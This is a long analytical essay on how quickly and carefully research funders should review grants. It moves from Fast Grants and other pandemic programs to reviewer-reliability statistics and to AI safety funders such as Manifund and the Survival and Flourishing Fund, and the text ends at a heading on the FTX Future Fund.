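Fast Grants funded a number of US trials of existing drugs, which seemed an obvious way to find a treatment quickly. Very few of the trials took place, usually because of delays at universities, especially at the institutional review boards that must approve research on people. Other university offices were also often slow to approve laboratory work.

In these cases a fast decision only moved the wait to a later stage. A trial might need four months for ethics approval. If the team can't start that process without funding, cutting the funding decision from six months to two days lets the trial start in about month four instead of month ten. If the team can seek approval while it waits for the money, the trial would start in month six even with the slow decision, so the fast one saves only about two months. A funder should therefore ask what else has to happen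 before work can begin. Mills's team recruited its patients in Brazil, and he credits the quick money with letting the team start there.

Speed can also lead to duplication. One Fast Grant went to Elizabeth Ogburn at Johns Hopkins for a platform to bring together teams running similar trials. In describing the grant, the program noted that most randomized COVID-19 trials were small, redundant or both. When many funders rush to fund the obvious projects at the same time, none can easily see what the others have just approved.

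### Top universities and outside critics

The founders had expected prestigious universities to find money easily and thought Fast Grants would be most useful elsewhere. The scoring gave no formal weight to an applicant's institution. Even so, a large share of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions. By August 2020 the program's website named about 110 recipients, roughly a quarter of whom worked at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco.

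These institutions may have had the best projects, and their scientists may have been short of money too. Many of the recipients had little or no other funding when they applied. But the reviewers came from top universities and labs themselves and had minutes to decide, so they might easily have trusted a name they knew. Konermann worked at Stanford and Hsu at Berkeley, so news of the program may also have spread through their networks. The list of recipients includes Hsu's own lab, with no explanation of how the program handled the conflict of interest. Separating these explanations would require knowing what share of all applicants came from the same institutions.

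Skeptics had predicted this outcome, arguing that reviewers without time to study a proposal fall back on vague signals of quality and may approve whatever comes from a famous researcher. Piper replies that ordinary review has the same weakness and that reviewers with more time still disagree about which good projects are best. That is a reasonable defense of Fast Grants in a comparison with the NIH, but unknown applicants are still at a disadvantage. The founders seem to have noticed this problem. According to the *Fast Grants* page of The Audacious Project, one of the program's donors, they planned to publicize the second call specifically to women and scientists of color.

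Several other researchers, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-constructed studies, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits and their donors. Stanford FSI's *The Uncertain Impact of Accelerating Science* says that results of pandemic research often reached the public before experts had reviewed them and encouraged politicians and doctors to promote unproven cures. That criticism isn't about Fast Grants in particular, but the program did require its grantees to post preprints. This helped other labs build on the work sooner and also meant that weak results would become public without expert review.

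David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University who studies scientific organizations, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that some scientists think the new technology donors treat science like the taxi business, as an industry ripe for disruption. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the experiments but said that such efforts are usually well intended but lack good evidence on whether they worked. His center had received a Fast Grant, so he had no obvious reason to be harsh. His description largely fits Fast Grants, which tried to measure its effect mainly by surveying winners.

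### Other fast programs in the pandemic

Fast Grants was not the only funder to move quickly in 2020, and the others used different kinds of reviewers.

| Program | Who reviewed | Time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, first call | 20 scientists from outside | 48 hours | target for a decision |
| Fast Grants, second call | outside scientists | 14 days | promised limit for a decision |
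| National Science Foundation, RAPID and EAGER | its own staff | usually under a month | time to funding |
| NIH, RADx-Tech | outside experts, many from industry | 35 days | average time to funding for successful applications |
| OpenCOVID19 | community members and other applicants | 10 days | median length of a review round |

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds most fields of US science outside medicine. Congress lets it approve certain small grants without outside peer review, and it already had two programs for such grants when the pandemic began. RAPID funds urgent work with grants of up to $200,000, and EAGER funds early, untested ideas with grants of up to $300,000. *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, found that the NSF made over 800 pandemic grants worth $140 million in 2020, nearly all through these two programs.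 The NSF made three times as many grants as Fast Grants, and their average size was similar, at about $175,000 compared with about $190,000. The NSF's pandemic grantmaking peaked in May. The NIH had accepted proposals since February, but its grantmaking didn't peak until September.

IFP attributes the difference mainly to internal review, because colleagues in one building can answer each other's questions immediately, while outside reviewers work by email around their own jobs. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the NIH also spent about ten times as much on pandemic research and the NSF had a tested emergency program ready. IFP also argues that quality didn't obviously suffer, citing successes such as the Johns Hopkins dashboard of COVID-19 cases. A list of successes is weak evidence of average quality, as IFP partly concedes. IFP's stronger argument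 is that in a crisis a few major successes matter more than the quality of the average project.

RADx-Tech shows that outside review can be fast too. The NIH set it up in April 2020 to get more COVID-19 tests made, and it mostly funded companies. Panels questioned applicants directly and helped them fix gaps in their applications on the spot. But the reviewers were experienced professionals who worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay, giving as much time in one week as the busiest Fast Grants reviewers gave to that entire program.

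OpenCOVID19, a volunteer research effort on the online platform Just One Giant Lab, avoided the shortage of reviewers by having applicants review each other's projects. In its last three rounds, a team could win money only if it had reviewed at least three other projects. The number of reviews therefore grew with the number of applications, and a typical project had four reviewers. Applicants marked their competitors down by about half a point on a five-point scale. If applicant reviewers are spread evenly across projects, this lowers every score by a similar amount and mostly preserves the ranking. The grants were at most €4,000, so a wrong decision wasted little money.

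The 10-day median also covers rounds run with a sister community, Helpful Engineering, whose first review took four days. The last OpenCOVID19 round took 28 days. The organizers slowed down as the emergency eased, as Fast Grants did.

The NSF's experience suggests that allowing staff to make fast grants isn't enough to get them to make many. When the RAPID and EAGER programs began in 2009, the agency's director urged staff to put up to 5% of their budgets into them. Lang (2024), in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*, found that the two programs together stayed below 3% of the budget even in 2020, and that their share has fallen since. Their use stayed low even though a 2013 study of their predecessor had found that about one in ten of its small grants produced transformative results.

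### What carries over to AI safety

The average Fast Grant was about $190,000, roughly three times the $60,000 that the researcher in the first section wants. If 20 scientists could responsibly award that much after a short review, the size of the grant doesn't justify making the researcher wait for months. But the funder may know almost nothing about the researcher, which makes a quick decision difficult.

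Fast Grants' reviewers could decide in minutes because other people had spent years checking the applicants. Universities had hired them to run labs, journals had reviewed their papers, and earlier funders had seen how they spent money. Mills thought this was why the program worked: "They found people who had a history being highly productive". Someone starting out in AI safety may have a recent degree and no publications. A reviewer with eight minutes would have to judge the application by the plan and perhaps the name of a university or a former supervisor, and strong applicants without connections would lose out.

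A funder can get some of the missing information by starting with a small grant. It could decide within a week to pay the researcher $10,000 for the first month, then look at the work before committing the other $50,000. If the project is hopeless, the funder loses a sixth of the money. This suits people who can begin part-time or between jobs. It is much less useful to someone who has to resign first, because they would be giving up a salary for one guaranteed month of pay.

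The founders say they chose the most obvious bets, and in the spring of 2020 reviewers broadly agreed that those were a cheaper test, an existing drug that worked, and a way to track new variants. AI safety researchers, however, disagree about which kinds of work reduce the danger at all. Reviewers can quickly judge whether a plan is competent, but a fast review can't settle that disagreement, so a fast program works best where the funder has already decided what it wants to support.

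The emergency also made scientists willing to review many applications quickly for free. At 4 to 8 minutes each, the first week's 4,000 applications required 270 to 530 hours of review, or 13 to 27 hours from each panel member within days. A fund with rolling applications needs reviewers every week, and it will usually have to pay them or ask for less of their time.

The second call, with an answer in 14 days and an exception for urgent cases, is therefore the better model for most safety funders. Two weeks of waiting would cost the researcher about $4,600 in salary. Quick science funding may also work outside a pandemic. Impetus Grants, which started in 2021 for research on aging, copied the approach, and FAS, a science policy organization, groups it with Fast Grants among programs that work on timelines of days to a month.

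Fast Grants could also review applications lightly because other institutions provided safeguards. Review boards, which frustrated its founders, protected patients from badly designed trials, and universities ran the payroll and were accountable for how the money was spent. An independent AI safety researcher often has no institution doing any of this. If the project could cause harm, for example by publishing a method that makes models easier to misuse, the funder may be the only one able to notice beforehand.

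## How much review a grant needs

More review is worthwhile if the value of better selection exceeds the value lost to delay plus the value of the time reviewers and applicants spend. A funder can roughly estimate each of these. How much review improves selection depends on how noisy reviewers' judgements are, which researchers have measured many times at science funders. There is little reason to expect reviewers to agree more in AI safety, where people dispute which kinds of work help at all.

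### How far reviewers agree

The usual measure is reviewer reliability, the share of the variation in reviewers' scores that reflects real differences between applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined four Norwegian funders, starting from 134,991 reviews written between 2013 and 2024. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, so more than 70% of the variation in scores did not reflect such differences. The funders averaged three to five reviews per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, they would have needed 8 to 15 reviewers per application.

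Earlier studies give similar figures. In *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, Bartoš and Martinková (2022) list 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund and 0.34 for the NIH. They calculate that with just under three reviewers per proposal and 18% of proposals funded, such noise would leave about 40% of the NIH's picks outside the true top 18%, even if reviewers judged quality correctly on average. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) recounts how Graves and colleagues simulated redrawing the reviewers of 2,705 Australian applications. Of the 620 that had won grants, 59% would sometimes have lost with other reviewers.

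In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement among the experts who assess these European Union research grants, perhaps partly because the proposals were so good. But reviewers can agree that all the applications are good and still be unable to pick the best one. Of the four Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest reliability, because its applications scored so much alike.

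Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that adjusting every score for the reviewer's usual strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%, so replacing harsh or lenient reviewers would hardly help. Reviewers mostly differ over particular applications, as when one likes a plan that another finds vague. Disagreement was about 15% higher among outside specialists than among other reviewers, and about 6% lower among reviewers who had to read in depth. Training reviewers achieves little or nothing, according to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024). A funder that wants less noisy scores therefore gains more by adding a reader than by asking the same reader to spend longer. Reading for longer can still reveal a fact that changes the decision, such as that someone has already built the proposed benchmark.

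Reviewers agree much more on some applications than on others. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, gave 605 experienced reviewers summaries of invented proposals. Agreement was 0.61 on a proposal without weaknesses and only 0.26 to 0.28 on proposals with a risky method, a risky investigator or both. These figures cover six scores for one proposal, so they aren't comparable with the Norwegian ones. Some reviewers scored the same summaries again two weeks later. Among the 26 who reread the proposal with the risky method, the second overall score was not consistently related to the first. The group is small, but the result suggests that some of the noise comes from the reviewer's mood or attention on the day.

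Reviewers of real applications agree most often about the poor ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers made the same funding decision on 81–82% of the weaker applications, but on only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Few real proposals are as free of weaknesses as the invented proposal.

### Whether higher scores mean better projects

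Reviewers could agree and still be wrong about which projects will succeed. In the best-known evidence, from about 130,000 NIH grants, those with scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*). *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, the range in which the NIH usually has to choose. Within that range, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have funded 58% of the more-cited half, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random.

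Both findings can be true because reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones but can't rank the sound ones precisely. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers might identify the top 20% and let the funder choose among them at random or by its own priorities. This is encouraging for funders who want to decide quickly, because spotting serious flaws probably takes less time than ranking good proposals.

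The NIH studies follow only funded projects, so they can't show what the reviewers missed. Wang avoids this problem by using 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024, and could trace later citations for about 70% of them. Rejected papers picked by average score ranked 7 to 11 percentile points higher in citations than papers picked at random would have, so average scores are informative even about rejected work. But those reviewers were judging finished papers, not plans for new projects, and citations are a poor measure of whether AI safety research improves safety.

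### What each extra reviewer adds

Averaging several scores reduces noise because reviewers' errors partly cancel out, while the real differences between applications remain. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3 and three reviewers, the reliability of the average score is 0.9 / 1.6, or 0.56. The formula, known as Spearman-Brown, holds if the reviewers are equally reliable and make independent errors. It also assumes that the scores measure what the funder cares about.

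An illustrative example turns reliability into value. A funder supports the top 20% of its applications, and a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.3. Project value follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 20% of a bell curve lies 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on average, so a funder that never made a mistake would support projects worth 2.40. Noise shrinks the gain of 1.40 in proportion to the square root of reliability:

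average value funded = 1 + 1.40 × √reliability

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Average value funded |
|---|---|---|
| none (random choice) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.26 |

One reviewer achieves more than half of the possible improvement over random choice. The next two add 0.28, and the seven after that add only 0.21 in total.

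Suppose each month of delay reduces a project's value by 5%. Going from three reviewers to ten raises the average value funded by about 10%, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than about two months. Going from one reviewer to three would be worthwhile even if it added 2.8 months, and three people can usually read a short application within a week or two. A second and third opinion are therefore almost always worth getting.

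The 5% is the hardest number to estimate. It would be about right if one waiting founder in twenty gave up and took another job each month. Richardson argues that AI moves so fast that starting months earlier matters, and gives the example of Timaeus, an AI safety organization that Manifund's regrantors funded before its larger backers did. But if founders keep waiting and the value of their work falls by 20% a year as the field moves on, each month of delay loses only about 1.8% of that value. Ten reviewers could then take about five months longer than three reviewers. At the other extreme, a response to a government consultation is worth nothing once the consultation closes, so no improvement in selection would justify missing the deadline.

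The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Longest extra delay at which ten reviewers beat three |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.9 months |
| Delay costs 2% a month | 4.7 months |
| Delay costs 10% a month | 0.9 months |
| Single-reviewer reliability of 0.2 | 2.4 months |
| Single-reviewer reliability of 0.5 | 1.0 months |
| Standard deviation of project value of 0.5 | 1.3 months |
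| Funder supports the top 5% | 2.2 months |
| Funder supports the top half | 1.4 months |

How much review a grant needs depends most on how much harm delay would do. A funder that doesn't know this could ask past applicants what they did while they waited and count how many dropped out.

### Reviewers' and applicants' time

The example so far leaves out the cost of reviewers' time. Suppose each reviewer spends an hour on each application at $100 an hour. A funder that accepts one application in five reads five for every grant, so seven extra reviewers cost $3,500 per grant. If that money comes out of the grant budget and the average grant is $60,000, the longest worthwhile delay falls from 1.9 months to 0.8. For grants of $500,000, it falls only to 1.7 months.

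Applicants usually spend far more time than reviewers do. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils. It estimated a total cost of about £24,445 per application, with 89% falling on applicants, 7% on reviewers and 4% on panel members. Including failed applications, the process cost 13% of the money awarded. Only 11% of the people surveyed replied, so the totals are rough, but applicants' share is so large that better data would probably still show them bearing far more of the cost than reviewers. On these figures, tripling the time reviewers spend would add costs equal to less than 2% of the money awarded.

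Austrian energy researchers spend even longer, about 50 working days on a proposal and 300 for each one that wins, according to *Can't We Do Better?* (Schweiger, 2023). *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that the effort wasted on proposals may be comparable to the total scientific value of the research funded.

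A funder that wants to save people's time should therefore shorten the form before it cuts the number of readers, as Fast Grants did. Extra readers only make applicants wait longer, unless each reader sends a list of questions.

### Projects that can do harm

In the example, about one project in six has a value below zero, but severe harm is extremely unlikely under the bell curve. In reality, a small grant can have a very bad outcome. In one of the Long-Term Future Fund's fictionalized applications, the applicant requests $40,000 toward a doctorate on the security of new biotechnologies, including how terrorists might misuse them. The work could help governments prevent such misuse, but a careless publication could alert attackers to the same methods, and the information could not be withdrawn.

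Suppose a project like this has an expected benefit of 2 and a 2% chance of doing harm worth 50, which leaves an expected value of 1. If a specialist's review has a 50% chance of catching the harmful case and never raises a false alarm, it adds 0.5. If each month of delay loses 5% of the benefit, the delay would have to exceed five months to outweigh that gain. Seven more general readers might add nothing, because they could all miss a danger that only a specialist would recognize. The funder should use the extra time to find the right person and wait for their answer. It can usually check for fraud and look into past conduct after it has said yes.

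### A few grants that matter most

*Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, by a part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, argues for light review. Long investigations of good or bad applications are wasted, because the good ones should be funded anyway and the bad ones should not. Most marginal applications would do only a little good, so it hardly matters which of them the funder picks. Investigation is worthwhile when a project could turn out very good or very bad and more work could show which. The post also cites another grantmaker's estimate that the best tenth of grants do at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. On this view, time spent on borderline cases would be better spent looking for outstanding projects.

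The statistics partly support this. Bartoš and Martinková note that most selection errors fall close to the cutoff, where swapping one project for another makes little difference. The argument is weaker if grantmakers can't recognize outstanding projects at first sight. The author's best guess is that more time on an application would rarely change the decision. The nearest measurement comes from a study that Wang cites, in which panel discussions moved roughly one application in ten across the funding line, more often down than up. The study doesn't show how often those changes improved the decision.

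Suppose a funder can support 20 of 100 applications, one of which is worth 50 and the rest 0.5 each. Its grants are worth 59.5 in total if they include the exceptional project and 10 if they don't. If longer review raises the chance of finding that project from 60% to 70%, the expected total rises by about 12%. That would justify about two months of delay, but even a week's delay isn't justified if the chance stays at 60%.

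Funders can look for exceptional projects by trusting a single enthusiastic reviewer, as Fast Grants often did. Wang tested a version of this on the rejected conference papers by selecting those that one reviewer had scored far higher than the other reviewers did, after allowing for the average score. On average, these papers received about as many citations as papers chosen at random. This is a reason not to treat one reviewer's enthusiasm as evidence, but average citations can't show whether enthusiasts are better at finding the rare project that matters more than all the others.

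### Errors that all reviewers share

Averaging reviewers' scores removes only the errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. If every reviewer overrates applicants from famous labs, ten of them will overrate those applicants as much as one does. *Peer review for science funding*, by Tartari and Kolympiris, describes another shared error, in which reviewers routinely mark down highly novel projects.

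Shared errors can matter more than the number of reviewers. Suppose even the average score of an unlimited number of reviewers correlated at only 0.5 with real value. In the example, three reviewers would then select projects worth 1.52 on average, and ten would select projects worth 1.63. An unlimited panel would reach 1.70, less than the 1.77 that a single reviewer achieved without shared errors. The longest delay worth accepting for ten reviewers would fall from 1.9 months to 1.3.

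AI safety is a small field, and many of its reviewers know each other and have read the same arguments, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. An outside reviewer may catch more of these than several additional reviewers from the same group.

Meetings can make the problem worse, because people who discuss an application influence each other. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that discussion is associated with more agreement within a panel but less between panels. In another study that Wang cites, two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. A funder can often skip the meeting and average scores collected separately, which also saves the days spent finding a time when everyone is free.

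### When the most optimistic funder decides

Careful review by one funder achieves less if another funder approves the project anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the action happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic person decides.

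Suppose a project has a true value of −1, and each funder's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. If the applicant can try ten funders, there is an 82% chance that at least one says yes. Quick programs make it easier to find that funder, since an applicant can apply to many of them in a few months. Regrantors also make it easier, because each can approve a grant alone.

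By the same arithmetic, a good project is more likely to get funded when there are more funders. A project with a true value of 1 has a 16% chance of rejection by any one funder and almost no chance of rejection by all ten. In the discussion of *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, one participant finds it unclear whether funding bad projects, which happens more with many funders, is a larger mistake than missing good ones, which happens more with few. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, noting that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity.

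*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that funders can also allow for the problem in their own decisions. If each of the ten funders approved only projects it estimated at 1 or more, instead of anything above 0, the harmful project's chance of approval would fall from 82% to 21%. The good project would still almost certainly find a funder, but it would need two attempts on average and wait longer.

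These figures again assume that funders' errors are independent. Funders who share advisers and opinions will make fewer mistakes that the others avoid, but they will also fund fewer good projects that the others have misjudged. For most new AI safety projects, the worst likely outcome is wasted money, so having several funders decide independently does more good than harm. Where real harm is possible, a funder should ask the others whether they have turned the project down and why, which can take a few emails over a few days.

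### Which grants suit a quick decision

Four features matter most.

| Feature | Suits a quick decision | Calls for a slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Losing the whole grant would barely affect the budget | One mistake would use up money for many other projects |
| Reversibility | The funder can stop after the first payment | The project would publish or start something that nobody can undo |
| Ease of judging | A work sample or track record settles most doubts | Informed people disagree about whether it would help or harm |
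| Timing | A job offer, event or policy deadline is close | The project would be worth nearly as much in three months |

Grant size alone justifies separate review procedures. *Two coefficient givings beat one twice as big*, a case for having more than one large funder, argues that the same funder should almost never assess both $100,000 seed grants and $100 million grants, because they call for such different timelines and tolerance for risk.

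The Long-Term Future Fund's fictionalized cases show how these features combine. One person wants $6,000 to work weekends on replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs. The request is small and the applicant has published related research, so two or three readers could decide within a week. The researcher who wants $60,000 has also published, and a funder can pay monthly and stop if the work goes badly, so two weeks should be enough. A request for $175,000 for three years of a PhD commits more money for longer, and the start of the academic year sets the date, so there may be time to get references and talk to the supervisor. The biotechnology thesis costs less than the $60,000 project but needs a specialist's opinion, however long that takes.

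An application that is hard to judge doesn't always need a long review. If reviewers disagree about which kinds of work help at all, more calls won't settle it, and the funder should decide based on its own view and answer quickly. A longer review is worthwhile when a reference, a specialist or a sample of the work could resolve the reviewers' doubts.

A grant can also need both a quick decision and a slow review. An applicant may have to answer a job offer by Friday and be proposing research that could produce a dangerous method. The funder can immediately approve funding for the first two months, on the condition that the applicant publishes nothing until a specialist has read it. The funder can then do the slow part of the review during those months.

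## Who makes the decision

Several AI safety funders let one person approve a grant alone, even though a second and third reader are almost always worth having by the previous section's calculation. That person may already know the applicant, doesn't have to schedule a meeting, and can say yes the same day. Most of these funders keep some check on the decision. Some review the grant before paying it, while others pay first and later raise or cut the person's grant budget.

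### Regrantors on Manifund

Manifund has funded AI safety regrantors every year since 2023. It divides donors' money among regrantors it has invited, though a donor can also add to one regrantor's budget or nominate a new regrantor. Each regrantor looks for projects among colleagues or in the proposals on Manifund's site, decides alone how much to give, and publicly posts a reason. Manifund then approves the project and sends the money. Manifund says a grantee can receive the money less than a week after the regrantor's recommendation.

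Manifund compares choosing grants to angel investing, so it looks for people who have spotted good researchers or projects before others did. It wants them to spend at least five hours a month on the work, and it tries to choose people from different cities, fields and employers. The first ten people it chose for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Joel Becker of the evaluator METR, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. Manifund mostly avoids professional grantmakers because they can already direct money elsewhere. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, partly because Longview rarely considers grants under $200,000 and a Manifund budget would let him make small ones.

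For 2025, Manifund announced budgets of at least $100,000 per regrantor, and thirteen regrantors gave away about $2 million. The terms for 2026 depend on how much Manifund raises. With $2 million, it would start 10 to 15 people on $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to another 20. That comes to $4 million and leaves money for top-ups to regrantors whose grants Manifund likes. Manifund also wants regrantors who work at AI companies to pay for part of their own budgets, now that many of them can afford to.

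The public reasons vary a lot in depth. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant with its amount and usually a comment. When Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how society should handle superintelligent AI, he disclosed that he had asked it to apply and explained how he thought its work would help. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, explained his $100,000 grant to Apart, a research and training group, in one sentence. Even one sentence gives a later funder more information than a database entry with no explanation, but it is too little to check the decision.

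Manifund can stop a grant by not approving the project. Its announcements for 2025 and 2026 don't list its reasons for refusing a grant. As a charity, it has to turn down any grant that isn't for a charitable purpose. A new regrantor should ask what else Manifund would block, such as a grant to a housemate or to a project that plans to publish a dangerous method.

### One-person programs

Leo Gao, who works at an AI company, asked Manifund for help with the logistics of small grants, sent a document for review, and opened his program the same day. He soon made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical safety work. In the call for proposals that Manifund quotes, he asked for ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund and ruled out incremental academic work. Gao appears to have put up at least part of the money himself, since Manifund describes his program as a pilot for regrantors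 who do so. The most the ten grants can lose is $100,000, which is low enough that a clear statement of taste and one person's judgement are probably sufficient for choosing them.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund works on a much larger scale. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 and has raised more than $30 million from several donors. Zhang can act on an urgent case without convening anyone. The main check on him is that donors can stop giving. Outsiders can see little of what he funds, because Manifund's grants database itemizes only 9% of the money Manifund estimates the fund has given. The donors may know far more, but other funders can't learn from Zhang's successes and mistakes, and applicants can't tell which projects he likes to fund.

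### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process (short for "simulation process") in its main rounds, and Lightcone Commons has its own version. Evaluators draw a curve for each project they want to support instead of voting. The curve shows how much good each further dollar would do, and it usually slopes down because the first dollars do the most. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, based on how much money it would trust each of them with. Software then simulates the evaluators taking turns, each putting the next dollar wherever they think it would do the most good.

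Suppose a funder trusts Ann and Ben with $50,000 each. Ann values the first $40,000 for project X at $1 per dollar and anything beyond that at 40 cents. She values the first $30,000 for project Y at 60 cents per dollar and the rest at 20 cents, and she sees no value in project Z. Ben sees no value in X. He values the first $30,000 for Y at 90 cents per dollar and the rest at nothing, and he values Z at 70 cents per dollar.

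Ann first gives X $40,000. Meanwhile, Ben gives Y its $30,000 and moves on to Z. Ann still has $10,000, but more funding for Y is now worth only 20 cents per dollar to her, so she gives the money to X. X ends up with $50,000, Y with $30,000 and Z with $20,000. If the funder had required both of them to agree, only Y would have received anything.

SFF designed the system to fund projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In its 2025 round, evaluators could publicly disown a recommendation, and at least two did so for the company Ovelle Bio, which still got a recommendation of $667,000. So a project can win a large grant with one or two strong supporters, even in a round that takes months.

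Other checks come at the end. The funder can adjust the final amounts, and Survival and Flourishing Corp, which administers the process, can decline to carry out a recommendation, as it did with some applications in 2026. That year it also asked nine outside organizations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. These checks mostly guard against harm and embarrassment, and do little to catch a merely mediocre project.

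In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz writes that he has been an evaluator in four SFF rounds. The latest had over 200 applications, even after the fund dropped those without an initial endorsement. The fund expected evaluators to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application, including meetings. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than the expected hours, sometimes several times as many, and still feels short of time. He is positive about the process overall and thinks people can't game it much without making it obvious.

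### Speculation Grants

SFF created Speculation Grants for projects that can't wait for a grant round. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* says the program began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and a combined budget of about $4 million. By February 2025, about 40 budget holders, called Speculators, had about $20 million between them. The typical budget was $400,000, and the average was around $500,000 (SFF, 2025).

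The applicant fills in the full application for the next round. Any Speculator can then recommend a grant and is expected to tell the others. If the Speculation Grant is Y and the round later recommends a total of Z, the applicant receives a further

max(0, Z − Y)

If an applicant has received $50,000 from a Speculator and the round's recommendation is $80,000, they get another $30,000. If the recommendation is only $20,000, they keep the $50,000 but get nothing more.

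The round also adjusts the Speculator's budget. In SFF's own example, Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for an institute, which leaves her with $150,000. Months later, the round's evaluators judge that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best dollar. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the program, has set the total to add to Speculators' budgets, and in the example this is enough to give each Speculator three times the judged value of their grants. Alice therefore gets $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000.

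With that multiplier, Alice breaks even if her grant is worth a third as much per dollar as the round's best use. A grant worth a tenth as much would return only $15,000 and leave her with $165,000. Tallinn could also choose a lower total, and then even a Speculator with good picks might see her budget shrink. If Alice is also an evaluator in the round, the software removes her own valuations before it calculates her result.

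According to the published 2025 recommendations, the recommended projects had received about $7.7 million in Speculation Grants, $0.59 million (about 8%) more than the round would have given. That excess came from seven recipients. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000 from Speculators, and the round then recommended $85,000. In 2024, according to SFF, the round endorsed $3.99 million in Speculation Grants, and the excess was another $0.85 million, or about 18% of the total.

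These percentages make Speculators look somewhat better than they were. The 2025 list leaves out organizations that got a Speculation Grant but no later recommendation, the clearest sign of disagreement. More than half of the listed grants were also for $40,000 or less, and many of these probably served mainly to get an organization into the round, since a Speculation Grant guarantees a place. Speculators also needed little foresight to back an organization like PIBBSS, a research group that received $20,000 from them before being recommended for over $1 million in the round.

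A later evaluation also cannot undo a payment. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommendation for one researcher over public statements it found objectionable, and the funders refused to pay the remainder, but a Speculation Grant had already gone out.

### Repaying direct grantors

Lightcone Commons' direct grantors closely resemble Speculators. A funder on the platform gives someone a budget to make grants between rounds, and the next round can repay that money. The same team's earlier program, Lightspeed Grants, tried something similar with "venture grants", which applicants could opt into if they needed an answer in less than 60 days.

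The platform's example is a grantor who gives a project $10,000. When the next round allocates money to that project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the rest. If the grantor started with $50,000, the possible results look like this:

| Next round allocates | Repaid to the grantor's budget | Further money for the project | Project's total | Grantor's budget afterwards |
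|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $46,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Taking the early money never leaves the project worse off. The grantor has in effect insured the project against rejection by the round, at a cost of up to $10,000. Everyone who funds the project in the round shares the repayment, so the funder who set up the grantor's budget splits the cost of projects the round funds but pays the full cost of those it rejects.

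By default, this rewards grantors for predicting what the round will support. A grantor who finds a project valued at $100,000 in the round gets back the same $10,000 as one who finds a project barely worth $10,000. If the round repays 80% of what a grantor gives, a budget of $50,000 will eventually fund $250,000 in grants, because the repaid money can be granted again. A grantor who prefers long shots and gets 20% back will fund only $62,500. The cautious grantor ends up with four times the influence, even if one of the long shots is worth more than all the safe picks together.

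Lightcone Commons encourages funders to correct for this by enlarging the budgets of grantors whose picks rate very highly in the round, and by partly repaying grants that nearly made the cut. Both are voluntary. SFF's formula rewards quality automatically, because a better rating brings more money back. Lightcone Commons' rule is easier to understand, but a funder that wants unusual projects should set aside the extra money in advance.

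Funders also choose how much to check before a direct grant goes out. They can review each grant themselves, have Lightcone's staff run through a checklist, or let the grantor act alone.

### The FTX Future Fund

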